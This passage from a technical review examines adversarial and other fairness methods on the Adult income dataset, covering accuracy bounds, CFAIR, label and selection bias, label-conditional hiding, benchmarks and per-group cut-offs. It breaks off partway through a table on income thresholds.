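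On Adult, they trained a small neural network in the ordinary way and then set a separate cut-off for each sex. Over 20 runs with cut-offs chosen for parity, accuracy averaged 83.2% with a parity gap of 0.3 points. With cut-offs chosen for equal opportunity instead, accuracy was 84.9%. Their adversarially trained network averaged only 78.4% and still had a gap of 7.2 points, so the training must have caused much of its loss in accuracy. Adversarial training can do better, as Zhao and Gordon's network at λ = 5 was 83.4% accurate with a gap of 3.2 points. These results suggest that nearly complete parity lowers a well-trained model's accuracy by one or two points on Adult. However, using two cut-offs requires knowing each person's sex at prediction time.

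### Why equalized odds has no such bound

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so equalized odds alone does not require any errors. The predictor's parity gap equals the difference in base rates, so the general form of the bound is 19.1 − 19.1 = 0.

An imperfect predictor that satisfies equalized odds has, as before, a parity gap of (true positive rate − false positive rate) × |b₁ − b₀|, so the bound becomes

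e₁ + e₀ ≥ (false negative rate + false positive rate) × |b₁ − b₀|.

Under equalized odds, the bound never requires more errors than the predictor already makes. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) write in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that the bound vanishes in this case, but strictly it reaches zero only if the predictor makes no errors. If a model misses 44% of high earners and flags 7% of low earners in both groups, the bound requires the group error rates to add up to at least about 10 percentage points, while the model's actual error rates add up to 29.

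Equalized odds can still reduce an imperfect model's accuracy, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. That loss depends on how well the columns separate high from low earners within each group, so more informative columns could remove it. The oracle's 6.4% loss under demographic parity would remain.

### Two adversaries and a balanced error

Zhao, Coston and colleagues designed a method, CFAIR, to achieve both equalized odds and equal error rates. It trains two adversaries to predict sex from Z, h₀ among low earners and h₁ among high earners. If neither can succeed, however well trained, any classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds.

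All the losses are balanced errors. For the income classifier, the balanced error B_Y is the false negative rate plus the false positive rate. For each adversary, it is the share of men taken for women plus the share of women taken for men. The objective is

min over f and g, max over h₀ and h₁: B_Y − λ · (B₀ + B₁),

where B₀ and B₁ belong to the two adversaries. As with LAFTR's group-normalised loss, an adversary gains nothing by always guessing "man". Because gradients cannot minimise a count of mistakes, CFAIR replaces each count with a cross-entropy loss in which the rarer class has a larger weight. A high earner counts about three times as much as a low earner in the income loss.

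The reason for balancing the income loss is less obvious. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, the difference between its error rates for men and women is

|e₁ − e₀| = |b₁ − b₀| × |false negative rate − false positive rate|.

High earners are more common among men, so a model that mostly errs by missing high earners will be wrong about men more often. With a false negative rate of 44% and a false positive rate of 7%, the formula gives 0.191 × 37 ≈ 7 points, close to the 7.3-point accuracy gap between women and men in Zhang and colleagues' adversarial model. Men and women have equal overall error rates only if the false negative and false positive rates are equal, and minimising the balanced error tends to bring those two rates closer together.

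On Adult, choosing a classifier for its low balanced error reduces accuracy. Suppose one classifier misses 44% of high earners and wrongly flags 7% of low earners, while a second has a rate of 18% for both errors. The second has a much lower balanced error (the sum of the two rates), at 0.36 compared with 0.51. But low earners outnumber high earners three to one, so the second classifier's overall error rate is 18%, compared with about 16% for the first.

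Zhao, Coston and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 60 units at values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000. They compared CFAIR with LAFTR, Edwards and Storkey's method, an ordinary network and a version of CFAIR that balances only the adversaries' losses. The groups' error rates differed by around 12 points under every method except the full CFAIR. At λ = 1,000, CFAIR reduced this difference almost to zero, but the sum of the two error rates rose considerably. The paper shows its other results on Adult only as graphs.

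CFAIR's almost equal error rates are less of an achievement than they seem. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network, trained on the same version of Adult, had group error rates that added up to 27.5 points. If CFAIR's rates are nearly equal and add up to more than that, each must be about 14% or higher. Predicting a low income for every woman would be wrong only 11% of the time. CFAIR must therefore have levelled down, making the error rates equal largely by making more mistakes about women.

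The version that balances only the adversaries' losses avoids much of this drop in accuracy. It also reduced the equalized odds gap more than LAFTR did, although LAFTR's loss has the better guarantee. Zhao, Coston and colleagues credit its use of two separate adversaries instead of one, and its cross-entropy loss, which makes better use of the data than LAFTR's absolute differences.

The full CFAIR lost less accuracy than the other fair methods on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years and the protected attribute is race. About 47% of these defendants reoffended, so balancing the loss hardly changes what the classifier learns. The result supports the explanation that CFAIR loses accuracy on Adult because that dataset has few high earners.

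### The achievable region

Comparing methods shows which is best but not how much better a method could be. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) criticizes earlier evaluations for this and estimates the limits of the task itself, on CelebA and on newer census data. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, by Zhao, Dan and colleagues, does something similar for Adult.

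Zhao, Dan and colleagues plot each representation Z by its information about income, I(Y;Z), and its information about sex, I(A;Z). Both are mutual information in bits, and one bit equals 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used earlier. The ideal point has all the information about income, about 0.81 bits, and none about sex, but no representation of Adult can reach it. They calculate how close a representation can come to that point along each edge of the plot.

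If Z contains everything about income, it must contain at least as much about sex as income itself does. On Adult this is 0.037 bits. In the other direction, if Z contains nothing about sex, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ H(Y) − |b₁ − b₀| · H(A),

where the entropy H is the information in the variable itself. On Adult the limit is 0.628 bits.

A representation with three values reaches this limit. With the base rates of the standard test set, it works as follows:

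| Value of Z | Men with this value | Women with this value |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 10.9%, all high earners | 10.9%, all high earners |
| "Low" | 70.0%, all low earners | 70.0%, all low earners |
| "Unclear" | 19.1%, all high earners | 19.1%, all low earners |

Each value of Z covers the same share of men as of women, so Z gives no information about sex. Given Z, income is uncertain only for people marked "unclear", and among them it depends entirely on sex. This uncertainty is the term the formula subtracts. A classifier that predicts a high income for everyone marked "unclear" is right about the men and wrong about the women, and its overall error rate is 6.4%, the same as the oracle's.

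Points between the two limits are also achievable. Given two representations, one can choose at random for each person which of them to use, and the result lies on the straight line between their two points. A representation on the wrong side of the line connecting the limits is therefore certainly not the best possible. As a formula, Z is suboptimal if

I(A;Z) / I(A;Y) + H(Y|Z) / (|b₁ − b₀| · H(A)) > 1,

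where H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about income that remains once Z is known. Zhao, Dan and colleagues estimated the information in four representations of Adult. The last column gives the left side of the formula, calculated from their estimates.

| Representation | Information about income | Information about sex | Left side of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a logistic regression | 0.170 bits | 0.103 bits | 6.4 |
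| Linear combinations of the features | 0.171 bits | 0.109 bits | 6.5 |
| Hidden layer of a neural network | 0.216 bits | 0.092 bits | 5.8 |
| The same, trained with a Wasserstein adversary | 0.202 bits | 0.068 bits | 5.2 |

All four are far above 1, so by the formula all of them are suboptimal. But this result depends on the strong assumption that the features determine income and sex exactly. The three-valued representation can exist only if an encoder can determine from the columns who has a high income. On Adult, even good models misclassify about one person in seven, and the network trained without an adversary captured only about a quarter of the information about income. Most of the distance to the limit is therefore probably information that the columns never contained, which no training method could recover. Zhao, Dan and colleagues extend the theory to noisy data in an appendix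 and argue that the main conclusions still hold, but they compare the Adult results with the noiseless limits.

The differences between the four representations do not depend on this assumption. Both neural networks retain more information about income and less about sex than either linear method does. Adding the adversary removed 26% of the network's information about sex and 6% of its information about income. Whether another method could have removed more information about sex for the same loss of information about income depends on how well the available columns can predict income, which the formula does not include.

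## When removing group information helps and when it harms

The accuracy losses on ordinary Adult data were measured on test data where sex and income are linked as they are in training. On Adult-Confounded, where the link reverses at test time, EIIL was far more accurate than ordinary training. So whether hiding sex lowers accuracy depends on the people and labels in the test set.

### Biased labels in training, correct labels at test time

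Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women are qualified for a job, but a recruiter has recorded 20 of the qualified women as unqualified. A model that classifies everyone correctly matches 180 of the 200 records, for a measured accuracy of 90%. A model that reproduces the recruiter's records scores 100% and has a demographic parity gap of 20 points. Measured against people's actual qualifications, the first model's accuracy is 100% and the second's is 90%.

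Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea on data to which they had added label bias and selection bias. Label bias means that the recorded labels are wrong in a way that depends on the group, as with the recruiter. Selection bias means that the sample misrepresents the population.

Real datasets seldom contain both the biased and the correct label, so Wick and colleagues simulated them. One dataset was entirely artificial. They made the other from the COMPAS data by treating the recorded reoffending as correct and corrupting some of the labels. They also assumed that the correct labels do not depend on the group, which is known as the "we're all equal" assumption. To make this true in COMPAS, they had to discard some people's records.

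They compared an ordinary classifier with three fair methods, none of which uses an adversary. The first reweights the training examples. The second penalises the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities on the training data, and the third computes the same penalty on separate, unlabelled data that lack the added selection bias. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured accuracy with the F1 score.

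The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when scored on the biased labels. On the correct labels they were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. The assumption that the groups are equal only partly explains this, since random guesses also satisfy parity without being accurate. When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference between the groups in COMPAS, the fair methods lost accuracy even on the correct labels when the label bias was small, and gained accuracy only when it was large enough.

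Selection bias gave a different result. As positive examples from the disadvantaged group became rarer in training, the ordinary classifier increasingly favoured the other group. The two methods that enforced fairness on the training data overcompensated and favoured the disadvantaged group. Only the method that used unlabelled data stayed close to parity and kept its accuracy. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that this method assumes the unlabelled data are already fair, and that it is not obvious how to collect such data. The meta-reviewer recommended the paper for its ideas, despite finding its experiments weak.

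### Why parity overshoots in a selected sample

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically how label bias and selection bias differ. Label bias changes labels but not features, so a model that selects equal shares of men and women in the biased data also does so in the population. Selection bias changes the mix of features within each group, so a fair model can look unfair in the sample.

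For example, suppose there are 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group has a degree. Of the people with a degree, 80% have a high income, compared with 20% of those without. The most accurate rule predicts a high income for everyone with a degree, which selects half of each sex. Suppose half of the high-earning women are missing from the sample. This removes 40 women with a degree and 10 without, leaving 60 with a degree and 90 without. The same rule selects 50% of the men in the sample but only 60 of the 150 women, or 40%. To close the gap without changing the men's predictions, a model has to also select 15 of the 90 women without a degree. In the full population, it would select 58% of women and 50% of men.

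Favier and colleagues tested the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues on artificial data with equal base rates. They added bias to the training data and measured performance on fair data. The method did best overall under label bias, but under selection bias it disadvantaged one group. Its adversary is trained only on the selected sample, so it can enforce a zero gap only in that sample. This supports the design of null-sampling, which trains the adversary on a separate, representative dataset.

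### When test data match training data

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) separates three aims that researchers often mix. The first is parity between groups, even at a loss of accuracy. The other two are the highest accuracy for every group, either on data like the training data or on unbiased data after training on biased data. Researchers first developed fair representation methods for parity and later applied them to the other two aims.

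Jones and colleagues call a representation Z effective if it is independent of A and ordinary training would have kept some information about A. They call it harmless if, on the test data, Z contains as much information about Y as the original features do. They prove that when training and test data come from the same distribution, no representation can be both effective and harmless.

If Z is harmless, it contains enough information to compute the best possible prediction, P(Y=1 | X). If Z is also independent of A, then so is this prediction. An ideal ordinary model keeps only what the best prediction requires, so it would have hidden A without an adversary, which means Z is not effective.

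The published proof is longer, and one of its steps, which the short argument does not need, is too strong. The proof divides the features into those caused by the predicted condition and those caused by A. According to that step, a representation independent of A cannot use any features in the second group. The artificial example of Zhang and colleagues contradicts this, because u − A uses A and is still independent of it.

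Both arguments assume that ordinary training works ideally. An ordinary model trained on few examples may learn accidental links between sex and income, and hiding sex could then improve accuracy. The theorem also doesn't quantify the loss, unlike the base-rate bound.

### Which kinds of bias an adversary can correct

Hiding A may help if the training data are biased and the test data are not. Jones and colleagues identified three ways in which features related to A can become misleading, and created each in medical images by altering one group's data. The income examples in the table are illustrations.

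| Disparity | What differs between groups | Change to half of one group's positive images | Example with incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the same condition appears in the features | Blurred them | High-earning women have different occupations from high-earning men |
| Prevalence | The base rate | Removed them | Fewer women have high incomes |
| Annotation | How people with the same condition are labelled | Labelled them negative | A survey records some high-earning women as low earners |

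Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans from five datasets. Grouping the images by sex, age, race or skin type gave eleven test cases. The test images were always unaltered. When the training images were unaltered too, adversarially trained models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or less accurate, for both groups.

With biased training images, the adversary helped mainly under presentation disparities, and only when the group was easy to recognise from the images. In those cases, accuracy improved for the altered group. The adversary brought little benefit under prevalence and annotation disparities. Across all three types of disparity, it performed better relative to ordinary training when the group was easier to recognise, with rank correlations of 0.60 for the unaltered group and 0.56 for the altered one. When groups were hard to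 recognise, it made predictions substantially worse for both groups.

By this standard, Adult is a mixed case. A classifier can predict sex from the other columns with 85% accuracy, which is favourable, but the most obvious disparity is in prevalence, which is unfavourable. However, the image results may not carry over to tabular data. Removing half of the positive images is also a milder change than the one in Adult-Confounded, so it does less damage to an ordinary model and leaves less for adversarial training to repair.

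### Hiding sex overall or within each income level

Overall hiding makes the representation Z independent of sex in the whole training set, which guarantees demographic parity. Label-conditional hiding makes Z independent of sex within each income level, which guarantees equalized odds.

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 20 |
| Women | 20 | 80 |

Suppose Z is a single bit and a classifier predicts a high income whenever Z = 1. Three possible representations are:

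| What Z contains | Correct, of 200 | All men / women with Z = 1 | High-earning men / women with Z = 1 | Low-earning men / women with Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True income | 200 | 80% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Sex | 160 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| A code for half of each sex | 140 | 50% / 50% | 62.5% / 100% | 0% / 37.5% |

Overall hiding does not allow Z to be the true income, because anyone who knows a person's income can guess their sex with 80% accuracy. Label-conditional hiding allows this, because Z is then the same for everyone with the same income, but it still rules out using sex as a shortcut. Under overall hiding, the base-rate bound limits even an encoder given every person's true income to 140 correct predictions. The code for half of each sex reaches this limit.

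Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, argue that overall hiding can create new bias in this way. Because parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ, overall hiding rules out equalized odds for any useful Z. In the example, Z = 1 for every high-earning woman but only 62.5% of high-earning men, whereas predicting with the true income would identify all high earners of both sexes. A positive prediction is also less reliable for women, since all 50 men with Z = 1 have high incomes but only 20 of the 50 women do.

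Parikh and colleagues also prove that label-conditional hiding survives a change in base rates, provided that the features of people with the same sex and income stay the same. Overall hiding does not survive such a change. For example, if half of each sex had high incomes, the code that had assigned Z = 1 to half of each sex would assign it to 31% of men and 69% of women. Adult-Confounded changes base rates in this way, so it favours label-conditional hiding.

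Label-conditional hiding has its own drawback when people with the same label differ between groups. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe in one group. In Adult, a high income can be $51,000 or several times as much. If high-earning men tend to earn more than high-earning women, the encoder has to hide that difference too.

### Why a perfect classifier fails the overall test

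Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Coditional Adversarial Debiasing*, prove a similar point for training data in which A and Y are related only because of how someone collected them. Let S be the signal that determines the label. In the linear case, Y = ζS and A = αS + noise, where α is zero in unbiased data. A perfect classifier outputs ζS, and its covariance with A is

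ζ · α · Var(S).

The classifier cannot change α, so a penalty on this covariance pushes it to reduce ζ, which weakens the prediction. A label-conditional penalty does not penalize the perfect output, because that output is constant among people with the same label and so has zero covariance with A.

In the first experiment, every cross in the 600 training images was green and every square was violet, while shape and colour were unrelated in the test images. The task was to recognise the shape. Ordinary training reached 81.9% accuracy, four earlier adversarial methods between 73.6% and 77.1%, and three label-conditional penalties between 84.0% and 85.4%. In the most direct comparison, which changed only the conditioning, a penalty on the mutual information between Z and colour gave 58.3% without conditioning on the label and 84.0% with it.

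The advantage was smaller on photographs of cats and dogs, where fur colour was the misleading feature. With light fur on 90% of the dogs and dark fur on 90% of the cats, accuracy on balanced test images was 80.0% for ordinary training, 75.9% for an overall penalty and 80.1% for its label-conditional version. When every dog was light and every cat dark, the label-conditional version reached only 61.5%, slightly less than ordinary training, because fur colour no longer varied among animals with the same label and there was nothing left to hide. The experiment with crosses and squares avoided this problem because Reimers and colleagues measured colour as a continuous shade, which varied slightly within each shape. Sex in Adult has only two values, so label-conditional hiding needs some high-earning women or low-earning men in the training data.

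The proof also requires A and Y to be unrelated in the population where the model is used. Reimers and colleagues give workplace absence as an example that fails this condition, since pregnancy creates a real link between sex and absence. Ordinary Adult data also fail it. Their result supports label-conditional hiding for confounded samples, but does not show which fairness measure to aim for when the difference in incomes is real.

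### The evidence on Adult

Parikh and colleagues compared both kinds of hiding on Adult after removing half of the high-earning women from the training and test data, which left about 31% of men and 6% of women as high earners. They used a method that estimates and aligns the groups' probability distributions, rather than an adversary. They averaged three runs and measured the gaps at two cut-offs. The lower cut-off, between 0.17 and 0.22, maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data.

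| Training | AUC | Parity gap, lower cut-off | Equalized odds gap, lower cut-off | Equalized odds gap, cut-off 0.5 | Accuracy, cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 84% |
| Overall hiding | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 78% |
| Label-conditional hiding | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 82% |

At the lower cut-off, overall hiding nearly achieved parity but widened the equalized odds gap by 12 points, as expected from the theory. At a cut-off of 0.5, the gap shrank to 6 points because the model predicted so few high incomes. Its accuracy of 78% is about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

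The figures for label-conditional hiding are doubtful. The paper reports an average equalized odds gap of 0.08 at the lower cut-off, but the individual runs it lists have gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48. The runs for overall hiding do match their average.

Dutch census data give clearer evidence that overall hiding can do harm. The task was to predict who had a high-level occupation, again after removing half of the positive examples among women. Overall hiding raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 at the tuned cut-off and from 0.06 to 0.22 at a cut-off of 0.5, while the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

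Hiding group information can help even when it is incomplete. On chest X-rays showing fluid in the lungs, a moderate degree of overall hiding reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02 with almost no loss in AUC, while the strongest setting left a gap of 0.05. Removing some information about sex helped because the ordinary model had kept far more of it than the diagnosis needed.

Parikh and colleagues also trained overall and label-conditional adversaries on the X-rays. New classifiers could still predict sex from the representations, with an AUC of about 0.95. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have reported benefits because their methods failed to remove group information completely. The leakage that Elazar and Goldberg found in tweets makes this plausible, but Parikh and colleagues did not repeat the earlier studies to check.

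### If the recorded labels are unjust

All these comparisons treat some set of labels as correct. *Don't Throw it Away! (2022)* instead describes recorded labels as proxies for what a decision-maker wants to know. If group membership has distorted the proxy, a model that predicts it well will make biased decisions. On this view, a loss of measured accuracy on Adult may only mean that the model has stopped reproducing unfair pay.

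Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer overall hiding to label-conditional hiding, but their argument relies on the income labels, so it is weaker where discrimination has affected those labels. If a woman earns less than $50,000 because of discrimination, label-conditional hiding makes her representation resemble those of low-earning men, even though she would be a high earner if she were paid fairly.

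Parity alone does not correct unjust labels, however, because it leaves open which women a model selects. Suppose fair pay would give men and women in the Adult test set the same 30% base rate of high income. Then 1,035 women with low recorded incomes should have had high ones. A model that reproduced every record would be 93.6% accurate by this standard. A model that selected 1,035 more women would be 100% accurate if they were all women who should have had high incomes, and 87.3% accurate if none were. It would be more accurate than the first model only if more than half of them were.

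If discrimination changes labels at random, with a probability that depends only on a person's sex and deserved label, a lower cut-off for women is enough to find the right women, as in the example of Goethals and colleagues. Favier and colleagues derive a condition that data must meet if this process distorted labels whose base rates were originally equal. The condition can be checked on Adult using Zhang and colleagues' counts.

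- Of the women whom the ordinary model predicted to have high incomes, 73% did. Random relabelling therefore cannot have taken away more than 27% of deserved high labels, and at most 0.109/0.73 ≈ 15% of women deserved one.
- Of the men whom it predicted to have low incomes, 15% had high ones. Random relabelling therefore cannot have given a high label to more than 15% of the men who did not deserve one, and at least 18% of men deserved one.

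No single base rate satisfies both limits, so random relabelling cannot explain the whole difference. If men and women deserve high incomes equally often, the unfairness must also depend on other things, such as occupation or having children. Applying the same correction to all women may then select the wrong people.

Some arguments for parity do not depend on the labels being wrong. Favier and colleagues describe a view in which fairness is a legal constraint that decisions must meet even though this lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues leave the choice between such aims to people who know the ethics of the application. The purpose of the prediction matters too. A lender who wants to know whether someone can afford a repayment needs their actual income, even if it is unfairly low. A recruiter who uses income as a sign of ability has much less reason to treat the recorded label as the truth.

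## How adversarial methods compare with other fairness methods

Results from two studies of Adult may not be comparable even when the researchers aim for the same kind of fairness and treat the recorded labels as correct. They choose their own data splits, features, models and settings, and these choices can affect the results more than the fairness method does.

### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

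Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) compared the Adult accuracies in five well-known papers for their fairness benchmark, *FFB*, and found differences of up to 17 percentage points. Results also differ between models that use no fairness method. Beutel and colleagues' network was 82.3% accurate with a parity gap of 19.1 points, while Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression was 86.0% accurate with a gap of 17.2 points. This 3.7-point difference in accuracy is larger than the loss from many fairness methods.

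Fairness results also vary by chance from one data split to another. Han and colleagues trained the same ordinary network on ten random splits of Adult. Accuracy averaged 85.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The parity gap averaged 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the equal opportunity gap averaged 7.9 points with a standard deviation of 2.9. Two runs of the same method would therefore differ by about three points in the equal opportunity gap on average.

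A single result also reflects one choice of λ. LAFTR was 84.0% accurate with a parity gap of 12 points in one experiment, and Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network was 83.4% accurate with a gap of 3.2 points in another. LAFTR was more accurate but had a larger gap, so these two results don't show which method is better.

A trade-off curve lets researchers compare the methods' accuracy at the same fairness gap, if all methods share the same data, features and splits. To draw the curve, they train each method at many values of λ, pick the best settings on validation data and plot the accuracy and gap of those settings on test data.

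At any given parity gap, a fairness method should at least be more accurate than a baseline that replaces a random share of the ordinary network's predictions with a prediction of low income. Replacing half of them halves the gap to 8.3 points and lowers accuracy to 80.3%, midway between the network's 85.4% and the 75.2% that comes from always predicting a low income in this version of the data. The adversarial network of Zeng and colleagues, with 78.4% accuracy and a gap of 7.2 points, is probably worse than this baseline, which would be about 79.6% accurate if the share were adjusted to give the same gap.

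### Adversarial methods under imbalance and correlation

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary networks with three fairness methods, LAFTR, CFAIR and FFVAE, by training about 3,000 models on Adult and on images of digits. All three methods use an adversary. FFVAE splits the representation into a part that predicts the protected attribute and a remainder, and its adversary keeps the two parts independent. The benchmark therefore cannot show how adversarial methods compare with non-adversarial fairness methods.

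Reddy and colleagues used age rather than sex as the protected attribute on Adult. They could change the disadvantaged group's size and its association with income by moving the group's age limits, while keeping the same 30,162 people in the training data.

| Setting | Disadvantaged group | Share of high earners in the group | Share of low earners in the group | People in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
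| Balanced | Aged 25 to 43 | 50% | 50% | 7,336 |
| Rare | Aged 71 to 74 | 1% | 1% | 208 |
| Correlated | Under 30 | 6% | 36% | 908 |

Every test set had equal numbers of people from all four combinations of age group and income. The next table gives the results for the balanced and correlated settings. The last column shows how accurately a new classifier predicts age group from the frozen representation, where chance is 50%.

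| Method | Accuracy, balanced / correlated | Parity gap, balanced / correlated | Age group guessed from Z, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 78% / 71% | 3 / 22 points | 66% |
| CFAIR | 82% / 80% | 1 / 2 points | 54% |
| CFAIR, adversaries' losses balanced only | 78% / 75% | 1 / 2 points | 52% |
| LAFTR for demographic parity | 71% / 66% | 3 / 17 points | 60% |
| FFVAE | 72% / 62% | 6 / 19 points | 93% |

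Correlation widened the ordinary network's gap by 19 points. LAFTR and FFVAE prevented little of this, whereas CFAIR prevented nearly all of it.

CFAIR's high accuracy is partly due to the test set. CFAIR minimises balanced error, and when half of the people tested have high incomes, accuracy equals one minus half that error. Without the balanced income loss, CFAIR was no more accurate than the ordinary network in the balanced setting. On Adult's usual test set, which has far fewer high earners, the full CFAIR loses accuracy.

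LAFTR's low accuracy may be due mainly to its small representation rather than its adversary. The representation had eight dimensions, compared with 16 for the ordinary network and 60 for CFAIR, because Reddy and colleagues kept the sizes from the original papers.

They averaged each result over three random seeds and then picked the best value in each column on the test set. The accuracy and the gap in one row may therefore come from different values of λ, so the rows are not points on a trade-off curve. This selection favours methods with more settings to try.

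Changing the age limits also changes the group's makeup. People under 30 differ from people aged 25 to 43 in education, occupation and marital status, so the wider gaps do not come from correlation alone. In the rare setting, the test set also contains only 52 people from each combination, so a true positive rate calculated from them has a sampling error of up to 14 points either way.

The digit experiments isolate the effect of correlation better, because the researchers could change only the background colour. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones. In the most extreme training set, 1% of even digits and 99% of odd digits had a blue background, but in the test set colour was unrelated to the label. The ordinary networks were 56% accurate, with parity gaps of 86 and 88 points. The LAFTR variants did somewhat better, with accuracy of 64% to 67% and gaps of 66 to 72 points. CFAIR,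 the best method on Adult, did no better than the ordinary networks. A new classifier could recover the colour from every method's representation with at least 96% accuracy.

On some of the less extreme digit datasets, colour was easier to predict from the adversarially trained representations than from those of an ordinary network, even though the predictions were fairer. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the methods improve fairness mainly by balancing the groups' weight in the loss, rather than by removing information. Their leakage test trains a new classifier to predict the group from the representation. This test is weak on Adult when one group is rare, because the classifier can learn to guess the larger group for everyone, which scores 50% on a balanced test set.

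Results varied with the random seed for almost every method, and LAFTR's varied least. Reddy and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' method with the original code, but dropped it because training remained very unstable even after an extensive search for good settings.

### Adversaries and direct penalties in one benchmark

Han and colleagues included methods without an adversary. They ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, with the same preprocessing for all methods and the same network for all tables. The methods fall into three groups:

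- Gap penalties add a smooth version of the fairness gap to the loss.
- Dependence penalties add a measure of the statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute. One of them, HSIC, checks whether people with similar predictions tend to belong to the same group.
- Adversarial methods include LAFTR and a version of Zhang and colleagues' design, in which the adversary reads only the prediction.

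HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness, especially on tabular data. A stronger penalty reliably produced a smaller parity gap for most methods. The exception was the adversary that receives only the prediction, whose results formed no clear curve when plotted and whose gap was not well controlled by changing λ. A penalty such as HSIC has an advantage here because it can be calculated directly from a batch of predictions, without training a second model that may lag behind the first.

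LAFTR's fairness gaps varied less during training than those of any other method, so not all adversarial methods are unstable. However, its overall trade-off was worse than HSIC's.

The benchmark may understate how well the adversary that receives only the prediction works. Han and colleagues trained it with gradient reversal and a fixed λ between 0.2 and 4, while Zhang and colleagues used a projection and let λ grow. Han and colleagues also trained for only 150 steps, whereas Beutel and colleagues trained for 100,000. If each step used one batch of 1,024 people, 150 steps covered the Adult data only a few times. Both the benchmark and Zhang and colleagues found training unstable, but the ranking may depend on this training schedule.

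### Adjusting cut-offs after training

A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary model and then choose a separate cut-off for each group. Zeng and colleagues found this more accurate and fairer than their adversarial network on Adult. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested cut-offs on a much larger scale, with equalized odds as the goal.

Each cut-off gives a group a certain true positive rate and false positive rate. Exact equalized odds requires a pair of rates that every group can reach. Groups whose incomes are easier to predict may then have to make some decisions at random, which wastes accuracy. Cruz and Hardt instead allow the rates to differ by up to r:

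|true positive rate of group a − true positive rate of group b| ≤ r, and the same for false positive rates.

Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model has gaps of 8.2 and 6.7 points, so it would satisfy this condition at r = 0.082. For any r, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the cut-offs that give the highest accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to methods that adjust cut-offs, because researchers required those methods to close the gap between groups completely while allowing others to leave some of it, and because the methods they compared started from different models. Suppose a fairness method that uses gradient boosting is 82% accurate with a gap of five points, while a logistic regression with adjusted cut-offs is 80% accurate with the same gap. The two-point advantage may come entirely from gradient boosting.

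Their solution, "unprocessing", keeps the fairness method's scores but chooses each group's cut-off for accuracy alone. If this raises accuracy to 84%, that is the accuracy the scores allow without a fairness requirement. The researcher then adjusts the cut-offs on the same scores until the gap is five points again. If accuracy is still at least 82%, adjusting the cut-offs works at least as well as the fairness method.

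The full comparison had five steps.

1. Train 1,000 models on each dataset, covering 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess every model on validation data.
3. Select the single most accurate model, ignoring fairness.
4. Adjust its cut-offs for each permitted gap r.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

The comparison used five prediction tasks from newer census data and one from a medical survey. In every case, adjusting the cut-offs of a single selected model matched or beat all the others, within the 95% confidence intervals. On three of the census tasks, the selected model had itself been trained with a fairness method. Its advantage was more accurate scores, and the cut-offs were then adjusted to make its predictions fair.

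Cruz and Hardt tested five fairness methods, none of them adversarial, and did not use Adult. Theory gives some reason to expect the same result for adversarial methods, because if an ordinary model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best way to achieve equalized odds. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on tables with many rows. On Adult, though, the small number of high-earning women makes it harder to choose the cut-off for women precisely.

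Separate cut-offs also make only one classifier fair. A data owner who sells representations cannot control the cut-offs that buyers choose.

In principle, cut-offs could even help on Adult-Confounded, where a model's true and false positive rates for each group stay about the same from training to test. If cut-offs gave every group a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the model would be right 80% of the time whatever the base rates. The model would still have to learn to rank people well within each sex from data with few low-earning men or high-earning women. Creager and colleagues did not test this approach, which would require group labels, unlike EIIL.

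### How the income threshold changes the results

All comparisons on Adult depend on the $50,000 threshold for high income. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with incomes in dollars so they could vary this threshold. Both the measured gaps and the accuracy that fairness methods lost changed with the threshold.

A simplified model of incomes shows why. Suppose two thirds of people are men, and the median income is $34,000 for men and $20,000 for women. Within each group, incomes follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.75 in log income. These numbers roughly reproduce the shares of men and women in Adult who earn more than $50,000.

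| Threshold | Men above it | Women above it | Difference | Women's share divided by men's | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26,000 | 64% | 36% | 28 points | 0.57 | 55% |
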